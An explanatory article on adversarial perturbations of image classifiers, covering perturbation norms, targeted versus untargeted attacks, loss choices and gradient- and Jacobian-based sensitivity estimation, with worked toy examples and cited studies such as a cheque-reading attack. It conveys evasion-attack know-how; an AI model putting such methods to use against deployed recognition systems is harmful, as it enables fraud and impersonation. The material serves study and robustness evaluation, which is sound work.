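# Adversarial Perturbations of Image Classifiers: Targeted and Untargeted Attacks, and the Two Steps of Saliency and Selection

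## What is an adversarial perturbation vector?

An adversarial perturbation vector is a list of small changes, one for each number in a digital image, that makes an image classifier mislabel a picture that people still recognise. Researchers usually write it as δ (delta). Adding δ to an image x produces an adversarial example, x + δ, which some papers call an adversarial sample. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) shows two versions of a photograph of a car. A trained neural network labels the original "car" and the altered copy "cat".

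The same paper describes the attacks known at the time as repeating two steps, first estimating how sensitive the classifier's output is to each input number, then using those estimates to select the changes. This description uses a few ideas from calculus and geometry, most of which can be illustrated with a four-pixel image.

The attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies such attacks as "evasion" and distinguishes them from "poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with the training data. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute with them, while a black-box attacker has to use the model's outputs or a substitute model. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot,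 McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes more levels of access, from attackers who have the training data and the whole network to those who have only a collection of past inputs and outputs.

### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image is a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one per pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. MNIST, a widely used benchmark of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 greyscale images, so each image is a vector of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, each with 3,072 numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly take 224 × 224 colour images, each with 150,528 numbers.

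A classifier is a function that takes such a vector and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

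Take a grey image of four pixels, x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and a classifier with two classes:

```
cat logit = −x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄  = 2.0
dog logit = 2x₁ + x₂ −  x₃ + x₄  = 1.8
```

Softmax gives 55% for cat and 45% for dog, so the label is "cat". The margin, which is the logit of the image's own class minus the logit of the competing class, is 0.2. An attacker who wants the label "dog" has to make the margin negative.

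A derivative states how fast an output changes when one input changes and the others stay put. Raising x₃ by 0.01 raises the cat logit by 0.03, so the derivative of the cat logit with respect to x₃ is 3. The gradient of an output is the list of its derivatives, one per input. The Jacobian stacks the gradients of all the outputs in a table:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat logit | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
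| dog logit | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the gradient of the margin, (−3, 0, 4, 0). Pixels 2 and 4 raise both logits equally, so changing them cannot alter the label. Darkening pixel 3 helps the attacker most, and brightening pixel 1 helps nearly as much.

This classifier is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every image. In a deep network the derivatives depend on x, and they describe the network's behaviour only close to the image at which the attacker computed them. Computing them takes a modest amount of computation, using backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients during training.

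### Two ways to pose the problem

The definition of δ that Papernot and colleagues use is an optimisation problem:

```
minimise    the size of δ
subject to  the classifier gives the desired output on x + δ
```

The desired output may be any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one particular class (a targeted attack). For the four-pixel image, one line of algebra gives the solution. If size is measured as Euclidean length, the smallest perturbation that produces a tie between cat and dog points opposite to the margin's gradient. It is δ = (0.024, 0, −0.032, 0), with length 0.04, and a slightly longer step in the same direction yields "dog". There is no such formula for deep networks, because the constraint is non-linear and the problem is non-convex. Attacks have to approximate, and a search can settle on a solution that is only better than its neighbours.

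The other formulation fixes the size in advance and asks how much damage fits inside it:

```
maximise    the attacker's objective on x + δ
subject to  the size of δ is at most ε
```

The number ε is the budget. For an untargeted attack, the objective is commonly the loss, which is the penalty that training would assign to the network's answer. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) states the white-box problem in this form. Suppose the budget for the toy image is 0.02, so that no pixel may change by more than that. The attacker's best option is to brighten pixel 1 and darken pixel 3 by 0.02 each, which lowers the margin by 0.14 but leaves the label at "cat". With a budget of 0.03, the margin falls by 0.21 and the label flips.

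A minimum-norm attack returns each image's distance to the nearest error the attack could find. A fixed-budget attack returns only whether it found an error within the budget. The model's robust accuracy at that budget is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. The distances are more informative because they give the robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if five images have distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 (0 means the model already misclassifies the image), robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.015 and 40% at 0.03.

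Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue from this that a single budget is a poor basis for ranking models. As the budget grows, robust accuracy falls faster for some models than for others, and two models can change order. When they moved the budget away from the reference value of RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust models, all ten ImageNet models they compared shifted by at least two places under the largest-single-change measure.

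Either way, the measurement can make the model look more robust than it is. An attack can miss perturbations that exist, so the distance it finds may overestimate the true minimum but cannot underestimate it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes the same point about fixed budgets, where measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower.

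### Measuring the size of a perturbation

So far, "size" has meant either Euclidean length or the largest single change. Both are norms, rules that measure a vector's magnitude as a single number. The table applies the four usual norms to δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0), which makes the classifier label the toy image "dog". (L0 fails one of the mathematical conditions for a norm, but researchers call it one anyway.) The last column gives the smallest perturbation size, under each norm, that makes the cat and dog scores equal.

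| Norm | Rule | Size of δ | Smallest size for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries that change | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| L∞ | largest absolute change | 0.04 | 0.029 |

The values in the last column come from different perturbations. Under L0 and L1, the smallest perturbation darkens only pixel 3, by 0.05. Under L2, it splits the change between pixels in proportion to the gradient. Under L∞, it changes both useful pixels by the same amount, since a second change does not increase the norm if it is no larger than the first. For the same reasons, L0 attacks on real images change a few pixels heavily, while L∞ attacks change nearly all of them slightly.

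Published L0 figures are not always directly comparable. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes, whereas Papernot and co-authors, in their earlier L0 attack, count each colour value separately. The L0 figure for the same altered image can therefore be up to three times higher when colour values are counted separately.

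A perturbation must also leave a valid image, so every entry of x + δ has to stay between 0 and 1. A white pixel, for example, cannot become brighter. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. Carlini and Wagner searched for perturbations using real numbers and rounded at the end. When rounding made an attack fail, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until it succeeded again, which worked in every case. They also made Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one level.

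A norm only roughly measures how noticeable a change is to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of a picture is almost invisible but large in every usual norm, because it changes nearly every pixel's value. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had participants strengthen a change to a photograph step by step until they could just see it; 42 of the 68 recruits passed the attention checks. Two of the changes to a picture of a cat each altered 288 red values, all by the same amount, so at equal strength the two changes were the same size in every norm in the table. The median participant noticed the change at 37 levels out of 255 when the values were around the cat's eyes, and at 62 when they were scattered. No choice of norm can capture this difference,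 because norms ignore where in the picture a change falls. The absolute thresholds may be too strict for practice, however, because participants had seen the original first, and someone checking images for tampering usually has not.

Salvatore and colleagues call an L∞ norm of 8/255 the most common budget for CIFAR-10. It allows each value to change by up to eight levels. Whether people can see a change that large depends on the image. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares perturbations of this size with harmless edits using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which identical images score zero. The perturbations averaged 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for saving the file again as a high-quality JPEG. On a minority of images, the perturbations were visible on close inspection. In *RAID* (2025),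 a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated pictures, the same budget gave an average of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the visible damage can differ considerably between two images with the same L∞ bound. Papers often call perturbations "imperceptible" based on the norm alone, without checking the images.

### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the minimum-norm problem with the L2 norm, a chosen wrong label and pixel values confined to their valid range, and searched for solutions with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. The networks they tested included several small MNIST digit classifiers and AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition the year before.

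The search repeatedly succeeded with tiny changes. Szegedy and co-authors reported distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. It was about 0.06 on MNIST and about 0.0065 on AlexNet, where it amounts to less than two levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

For comparison, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of the MNIST perturbations, left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Its accuracy was zero on the adversarial examples made for it. This difference must be due to the direction of the change rather than its size.

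Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including ones with a different architecture or different training data. This was evidence against the idea that the errors were specific to each network, but it did not explain their cause. Early guesses were extreme non-linearity and overfitting. The function that a network learns might be so irregular that small regions of wrong answers are scattered throughout the input space.

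### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite: networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Consider a unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, giving w·x. Adding δ changes the sum by w·δ. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the most damaging δ raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each input then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight, and all the contributions have the same sign. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the sum moves by

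```
ε × m × n
```

Let ε be 8/255 and m be 0.01. One input moves the sum by about 0.0003, a negligible amount. Together, the 784 inputs of an MNIST image move it by 0.25, the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.96, and the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet image by 47. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is 0.031 in all three cases.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each input goes up or down by ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total is about ε × m × √n, assuming the weights have similar magnitudes. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is 0.017, or 1/55 of the total from the aligned perturbation. This calculation explains the 2013 noise comparison.

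The calculation assumes that m stays at 0.01 as the images grow. If networks with larger inputs have smaller weights, for example in proportion to 1/√n, the aligned total still grows, but much more slowly, with √n instead of n.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument by computing perturbations as if networks were linear and checking whether they worked. The method is exact for a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s, because that model is linear, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, a single step along the sign of the gradient made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of its MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is a quarter of the brightness range, which is large, but they argue that people can still read the digits easily because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. They also traced the logits along the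 direction of attack and found wide, continuous stretches of wrong answers rather than the isolated points that the "tiny pockets" view predicts.

Later evidence for linearity is mixed. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and found that the logit of the attacker's class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity exactly. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that their input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function within each region. If the linearity argument held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would share a region. The paper found that they did not, and that the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The two findings are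 compatible, since a line of many short segments can still be nearly straight. Linearity is then an approximation over the distance an attack covers, and its error matters. Salvatore and colleagues note that attacks which recompute the gradient after each small step beat attacks that take one large step, an advantage they would not have if the model were truly linear.

There are also competing explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, in overlapping directions, so changing one feature also affects others. Salvatore and colleagues sampled the images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a given class and estimated that they spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of the class. If every class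 fills nearly the whole space, any image lies close to all of them. They also report that researchers have reached no consensus on the cause. An attacker doesn't need to know the cause, as long as the gradient at x predicts the effect of a small step reasonably well.

The fast one-step attack also made adversarial training practical. This defence generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Szegedy and co-authors had tried it in 2013, but their optimiser was too slow to use at scale. With the one-step method, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the deeper network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate near 90%. Adversarial training has since become the dominant defence, but it is only partly effective.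 Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied, a conventional network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255, and one of the most robust networks reached 71%.

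## How does forcing any wrong answer differ from forcing a chosen one?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than the source class, the class the image belongs to. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target class, which the attacker chose beforehand. The two goals differ only when there are three or more classes. With two, as in the cat-and-dog example, there is only one wrong label, so the goals are the same.

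### Four goals and several names for them

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues distinguish four goals. Handwritten digits can illustrate all of them.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | a less certain answer | the probability of "7" for a picture of a 7 drops from 0.99 to 0.6 |
| Misclassification | any wrong class | the network reads the 7 as some other digit |
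| Targeted misclassification | a chosen class, from any input | the network reads a set of speckles as a 4 |
| Source/target misclassification | a chosen class, from an image of another class | the network reads a 0 with a few altered pixels as a 7 |

Here, "untargeted attack" means the goal in the second row, and "targeted attack" means the one in the last. The third goal's name is misleading because most later papers use "targeted" for attacks that start from a real image. An input made for the third goal need not depict anything. Papernot and colleagues cite Nguyen and co-authors, who produced noise that a network labelled "television" with high confidence. Papernot's group also ran its own algorithm on a blank image, once for each digit. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result visibly resembled the target digit, so the network's answer was arguably right.

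Confidence reduction can matter where uncertain cases get special treatment. The taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends images to human analysts when its confidence is low. Among 4,600 such images, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

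Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call the two main goals "error-generic" and "error-specific". They avoid "targeted" because earlier security research had used the word for an attack on particular inputs, such as those of one user. The choice of which inputs to attack is independent of the choice of which error to cause. For example, an attack meant to make a face recognition system fail on one man's photographs, whatever name it returns, is targeted in the older sense and untargeted in the newer one.

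Both senses are still in use. In NIST's section on evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the adversarial example's class, and untargeted if the result may be "any other incorrect class". In the same document, "targeted poisoning" means corrupting the model's answers on a few particular samples. The document's general description of evasion mentions only a class of the attacker's choice, which, read literally, would exclude untargeted attacks.

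### The conditions on the logits

Write Z_i for the logit of class i, s for the source class and t for the target class. The two goals are then:

```
untargeted:  Z_i(x + δ) > Z_s(x + δ)   for at least one class i other than s
targeted:    Z_t(x + δ) > Z_i(x + δ)   for every class i other than t
```

With 1,000 classes, each line stands for 999 comparisons. An untargeted attack succeeds if any one of its comparisons holds, while a targeted attack needs all 999 to hold.

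A small linear classifier shows why the other classes matter. It has four pixels and three classes, and every pixel of the image is 0.5:

```
A logit = 2x₁ + x₂              + 0.6 = 2.1
B logit =       x₂ + 2x₃              = 1.5
C logit =      −x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄  − 0.3 = 1.2
```

Suppose a classifier labels an image A, and an attacker who may change only one pixel wants the label to be C. Darkening pixel 1 lowers A's logit quickly but leaves B's at 1.5 and C's at 1.2. The label therefore changes to B once the pixel has been darkened by more than 0.3. Darkening it by 0.45 brings A's logit down to C's, but B's is still higher, and the label stays B even if the pixel is made completely black. Darkening pixel 2 works because it lowers A's and B's logits while raising C's.

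| Change | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.10 | 1.50 | 1.20 | A |
| pixel 1 down by 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 | B |
| pixel 2 down by 0.46 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.66 | C |

Brightening pixel 4 by just over 0.45 also changes the output to C. Brightening pixel 3 never does, because it raises the logits of B and C equally and B stays 0.3 ahead. For an untargeted attacker, the changes to pixels 1 and 2 both succeed, and changing pixel 1 by 0.3 would nearly have been enough. An attacker who wants C has to consider all three logits.

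Some targeted attacks consider only two classes when choosing each step. DeepFool is an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, finds the nearest class boundary and steps towards it. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) adapts DeepFool to always step towards the boundary between the source and target classes. Each step no longer compares all the other classes, which reduces its computation by a factor of the number of classes. The attack keeps stepping until the network outputs the target label, so it doesn't stop if the image is assigned to a third class.

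In their example, ordinary DeepFool made the classifier label a goose as an albatross with 48.57% confidence, just above the 48.51% for goose. The targeted version made it label the goose as a mongoose with 95.10% confidence, and the perturbation was visibly larger in the magnified images. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a class, because the targeted version also lets the user set a minimum confidence.

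### The matching losses

A label either changes or stays the same, so the conditions above don't indicate whether a search is getting closer to meeting them. Attacks therefore replace them with a loss that varies smoothly. The two usual choices are the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of a class's softmax probability p, and the margin loss, which compares logits directly.

| Loss | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
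|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | raise −log p_s | lower −log p_t |
| Margin | raise (highest logit other than Z_s) − Z_s above 0 | lower (highest logit other than Z_t) − Z_t below 0 |

With cross-entropy loss, the two attacks differ only in the label used to compute the loss and the sign of the step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes stepping along the sign of the gradient of the true class's loss to cause any error, and against the sign of the gradient of the chosen class's loss to cause a specific one. *Building Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks without Security through Obscurity* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2016) formulates both attacks as optimisation problems with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

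Cross-entropy has no single value at which an attack starts to succeed. With three classes, the label is certainly right if p_s is above 1/2 and certainly wrong if it is below 1/3. In between, the result depends on how the other two classes split the remaining probability. Lowering pixel 1 in the example can never make C win, yet lowering it by 0.45 reduces the targeted cross-entropy for C from 1.57 to 1.21. The targeted margin loss also falls, from 0.9 to 0.3, but it stays above zero, the threshold for success. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out the corresponding property of the untargeted margin loss: if an adversarial example exists within the budget, the loss's maximum there is positive.

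The gradients differ as well. For the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

```
(p_s − 1) ∇Z_s + sum over i ≠ s of p_i ∇Z_i
```

where ∇Z_i is the gradient of class i's logit. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_s is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the whole expression nearly vanishes. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network on which nearly every entry of this gradient was exactly zero, because the computer had rounded it off. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no label, was enough to make the attack work much better. The targeted loss does not have this problem at the start of an attack. With p_s near 1 and p_t near 0, its gradient is approximately ∇Z_s − ∇Z_t, which is the gradient of the margin between source and target.

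The choice of loss affects the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images. With randomly chosen targets and the same method of keeping pixels in range, attacks using cross-entropy produced an average L2 perturbation of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss, and every attack with either loss succeeded. They attribute the gap to the slope of cross-entropy, which changes so much during the search that no fixed weighting between the loss and the size of δ works throughout.

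Croce and Hein ran their untargeted iterative gradient attack on 43 models trained to resist L∞ perturbations. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss, and 48.5% with their own loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits so that rescaling the logits has no effect. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable single choice, but cross-entropy beat it on some models, and switching between cross-entropy and a margin-type loss during a run beat either one alone.

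If the margin only just crosses zero, a small further change to the image may undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a setting, κ (kappa), that rewards a larger margin until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. Biggio and Roli go further, calling it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that a real attacker would use all the perturbation allowed to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

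### Why every targeted success is also an untargeted one

A perturbation that makes the classifier answer t has also made it answer something other than s. The perturbations that achieve an untargeted attack are therefore exactly those that achieve a targeted attack on one wrong class or another. It follows that the smallest untargeted perturbation is as large as the smallest one for the easiest target. If d(t) is the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches class t, then

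```
d(untargeted) = the smallest d(t) over all classes t other than s
```

In the three-class example, the L2 distance is 0.212 to B and 0.225 to C, so the untargeted distance is 0.212. Under the L∞ norm, C is closer than B, at 0.1125 compared with 0.15, because changing any of the four pixels can help reach C, but only two can help reach B. The nearest wrong class is not always the one with the second-highest logit.

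Carlini and Wagner used this containment argument to set untargeted attacks aside. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, though often less accurate, way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. It can be less accurate because the equation holds for the true minima, which a search can miss, and an untargeted search may not find the easiest target.

The example shows how an untargeted attack can fail when a wrong answer is within reach. An L∞ budget of 0.13 is enough to reach C but not B. An untargeted attack that starts at the original image and follows the margin loss compares A with the highest-scoring other class, B. It darkens pixel 1 and brightens pixel 3 by 0.13 each, then stops with A still ahead of B by 0.08, because pixels 2 and 4 don't affect the gap between A and B. A targeted attack on C changes all four pixels by 0.13 and succeeds, with logits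 of 1.85 for C, 1.71 for A and 1.63 for B. Starting the untargeted attack from a random point within the budget would help only about 9% of the time, because B is the highest-scoring other class at the remaining 91% of starting points. Cross-entropy loss gives every other class some weight, so a single signed step on it changes all four pixels and causes a misclassification.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, measured how often an untargeted attack finds an existing error in linear classifiers. PGD, or projected gradient descent, takes repeated gradient steps and moves the image back inside the perturbation budget if it leaves. They generated a million random three-class classifiers and gave the attack two random starts. Where an error existed, the untargeted attack found it 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when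 both wrong classes were within reach, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. Running a targeted attack once for each wrong class found an error every time.

Gowal and colleagues also prove that this must be so for linear models, provided that the allowed set of images is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The difference between two logits is then a linear function, which has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. The untargeted margin loss takes the maximum of several such functions, so it can have a separate peak for each rival class. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and they constructed cases in which the ordinary search does better. Their linear results still suggest that an untargeted search misses most often when few wrong classes are within reach, as with a robust model, so it may overestimate robustness most for the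 best models.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a more practical reason to try both kinds of attack. Many untargeted attacks lower confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise confidence in another, and these are not exact opposites. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, also uses both. It counts any wrong label as a success, but two of its four component attacks aim at nine target classes in turn, which covers every wrong answer on a ten-class dataset but leaves 990 untried on ImageNet.

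Researchers disagree about which kind of attack is "stronger" because they use the word in different senses. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) reports that Carlini and Wagner consider targeted attacks stronger, while Kurakin and co-authors (2018) consider them much weaker. It sides with Kurakin because the targeted attacks it tested lowered accuracy less than the untargeted ones. A method that can force any chosen label is more capable than one that can only cause errors. But for a given image and budget, requiring one particular label can only make success rarer, so a test that counts successes will make the targeted attack look weak.

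### Which target?

Results for targeted attacks are hard to interpret without knowing how the target was chosen. Carlini and Wagner define three ways of choosing it. The average case uses a wrong class picked uniformly at random. The other two require attacking every wrong class. The best case is the class that was easiest to reach, and the worst case is the hardest. In the three-class example, B is the best case and C the worst under the L2 norm, and the reverse is true under L∞.

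By the containment argument, the best case is a thorough untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner note that a best-case attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy therefore needs no change for the 20% of images that the classifier already gets wrong.

Attacking all 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet picture takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 at random. A sample that size usually misses both the easiest and the hardest of the 999 targets, so their figures understate the gap between the two.

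Kurakin and colleagues instead targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability for the original image. This class is usually very unlike the true one, but it isn't necessarily the hardest to reach. In the example, C is the least likely label but the easiest to reach under L∞.

### When an attacker needs a particular error

A spam filter or malware detector usually has two possible answers, and an attacker wants it to label a malicious input harmless, so any error will do. With some other systems, an attacker may want either any wrong answer or a chosen one. NIST cites printed spectacle frames that let the wearer either evade a face recognition system, for which any wrong identity is enough, or impersonate a specific person, for which the system must return that person's identity.

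An attack on cheque-reading software has to force a chosen wrong answer. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, attacked software that most of the major US banks use for mobile deposits, and made it read a cheque for $401 as one for $701. Such software has one model for the amount in figures and another for the amount in words, and flags the cheque if the two disagree. An untargeted attack on either model would therefore only get the cheque flagged. Both models have to give the same wrong amount, and with high confidence, because the software also flags uncertain readings. The choice of amount is limited too, since each model reports only its few most probable readings, and the two lists may share only the true amount. The attack worked on 19 of 111 cheques.

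Strictly, the fraudster's goal lies between the two standard ones, because any larger sum that both models can be made to read would do, not only $701. In general, an attacker has a set of acceptable wrong answers, which includes every wrong answer in an untargeted attack and only one in a targeted attack. The containment argument also applies to sets between these extremes. The smallest sufficient perturbation is the smallest one that produces any answer in the set.

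On ImageNet, an untargeted attack probably counts too many errors as successes. Kurakin and colleagues observed that with 1,000 classes such attacks can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They targeted the class the classifier rated least likely to get more interesting errors, such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured which wrong labels adversarial examples receive. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, built perturbations on one network and recorded the wrong labels that another network gave. Of the resulting 289,244 adversarial examples, 71% received a label that the second network had ranked among its five most probable for the unaltered photograph. Of those made from pictures of dogs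 and other canines, 84.6% received another canine label. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a wrong label picked at random would be canine about 13% of the time. For cats and their relatives, which have 13 classes, the rate was 51.3%, compared with about 1% for a random pick.

These perturbations were large, up to 38/255 per colour value for one of the two attacks, and all the errors occurred on a network other than the one the attacker had used to create them. The percentages may differ when an attacker works directly on the target model, but they still weaken any claim that an untargeted success rate on ImageNet measures danger. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign, and recommend that researchers report which wrong classes their attacks produce.

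## How does an attack measure which pixels matter?

An attacker who wants to change as little of an image as possible needs to know how the classifier would respond to a change in each pixel. In *Distillation as a Defense*, Papernot and colleagues make this the first of two steps in a general description of attacks:

1. Sensitivity estimation: at the current image, estimate how strongly a change in each input number would push the classifier towards another class.
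2. Perturbation selection: use those estimates to choose which inputs to change, in which direction and by how much.

If the classifier gives the altered image the label the attacker wanted, the attack ends. Otherwise the attacker replaces x with x + δ and repeats both steps, because the sensitivities may differ at the new image.

Papernot and colleagues based this framework on two attacks, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and co-authors and their own earlier Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). They wanted to understand which weakness the two attacks exploit, compare the attacks' strengths, and provide a basis for later work. The framework also suits defensive distillation, the defence they propose in the same paper, which tries to reduce the sensitivities measured in the first step. The fast gradient sign method goes through the steps once, while JSMA repeats them, changing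 two pixels per round for about 16 rounds on a typical MNIST digit.

### The loss gradient and the Jacobian

Both attacks measure sensitivity with derivatives. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has one entry per input value. JSMA uses the Jacobian, which has a row of that length for each class. For an MNIST digit, the gradient has 784 entries and the Jacobian has 7,840.

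The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. Each class's weight is its probability minus its label, which is 1 for the true class s and 0 for the others. Differentiating the loss, −log p_s = log(sum of e^Z_i) − Z_s, with respect to each logit gives these weights.

Take the four-pixel classifier with classes A, B and C, at the image where every pixel is 0.5. The logits are 2.1, 1.5 and 1.2, so the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21. The Jacobian of the logits is:

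| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

If A is the true class, the weights are −0.49, 0.28 and 0.21, and

```
−0.49 × (2, 1, 0, 0) + 0.28 × (0, 1, 2, 0) + 0.21 × (0, −1, 2, 2)
    ≈ (−0.98, −0.42, 0.98, 0.42)
```

An untargeted attacker can raise the loss by darkening pixels 1 and 2 and brightening pixels 3 and 4. Pixels 1 and 3 matter more than twice as much as the others.

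The sum loses some of the information in the Jacobian. For an attacker who wants class C, the gradient of −log p_C is about (1.02, 1.58, −1.02, −1.58), so brightening pixel 3 looks about two-thirds as useful as brightening pixel 4. But the third column of the Jacobian shows that brightening pixel 3 alone can never produce C, because it raises B just as fast. An attacker with the whole Jacobian can see this and combine its rows in other ways.

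In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues call methods based on the Jacobian "much more powerful" than the earlier gradient methods. That claim seems too strong if it refers to the measurement itself. An attacker can get the gradient of any single quantity built from the logits, such as C's logit minus B's, without computing the full Jacobian. The Jacobian also lets the attacker decide how to weigh the classes after computing it, separately for each pixel.

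Papernot and colleagues mention another measure of sensitivity, called local distribution smoothness. It measures how far the whole set of output probabilities shifts when the input changes, and computing it requires approximating the network's second derivatives. Miyato and colleagues used it to train more accurate classifiers and reported no attacks with it.

### Computing the Jacobian layer by layer

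Each layer of a simple feedforward network multiplies the previous layer's values by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each result. If h_k is the list of values in layer k, W_k its weights, b_k its biases and f its activation function, the chain rule gives the derivatives of each layer from those of the layer before:

```
values:       h_k = f(W_k h_(k−1) + b_k),   with h_0 = x
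derivatives:  J_k = D_k W_k J_(k−1),        with J_0 = the identity table
```

Here J_k holds the derivatives of layer k's values with respect to the input, and D_k holds the slopes of the activation function at the values that this particular image produces. For a network with K layers, the Jacobian is the product

```
J = D_K W_K × … × D_2 W_2 × D_1 W_1
```

The weights are the same for every image, but the slopes depend on the image, so the attacker has to recompute J after each change. The logits have no activation function, so J for the logits does not include D_K.

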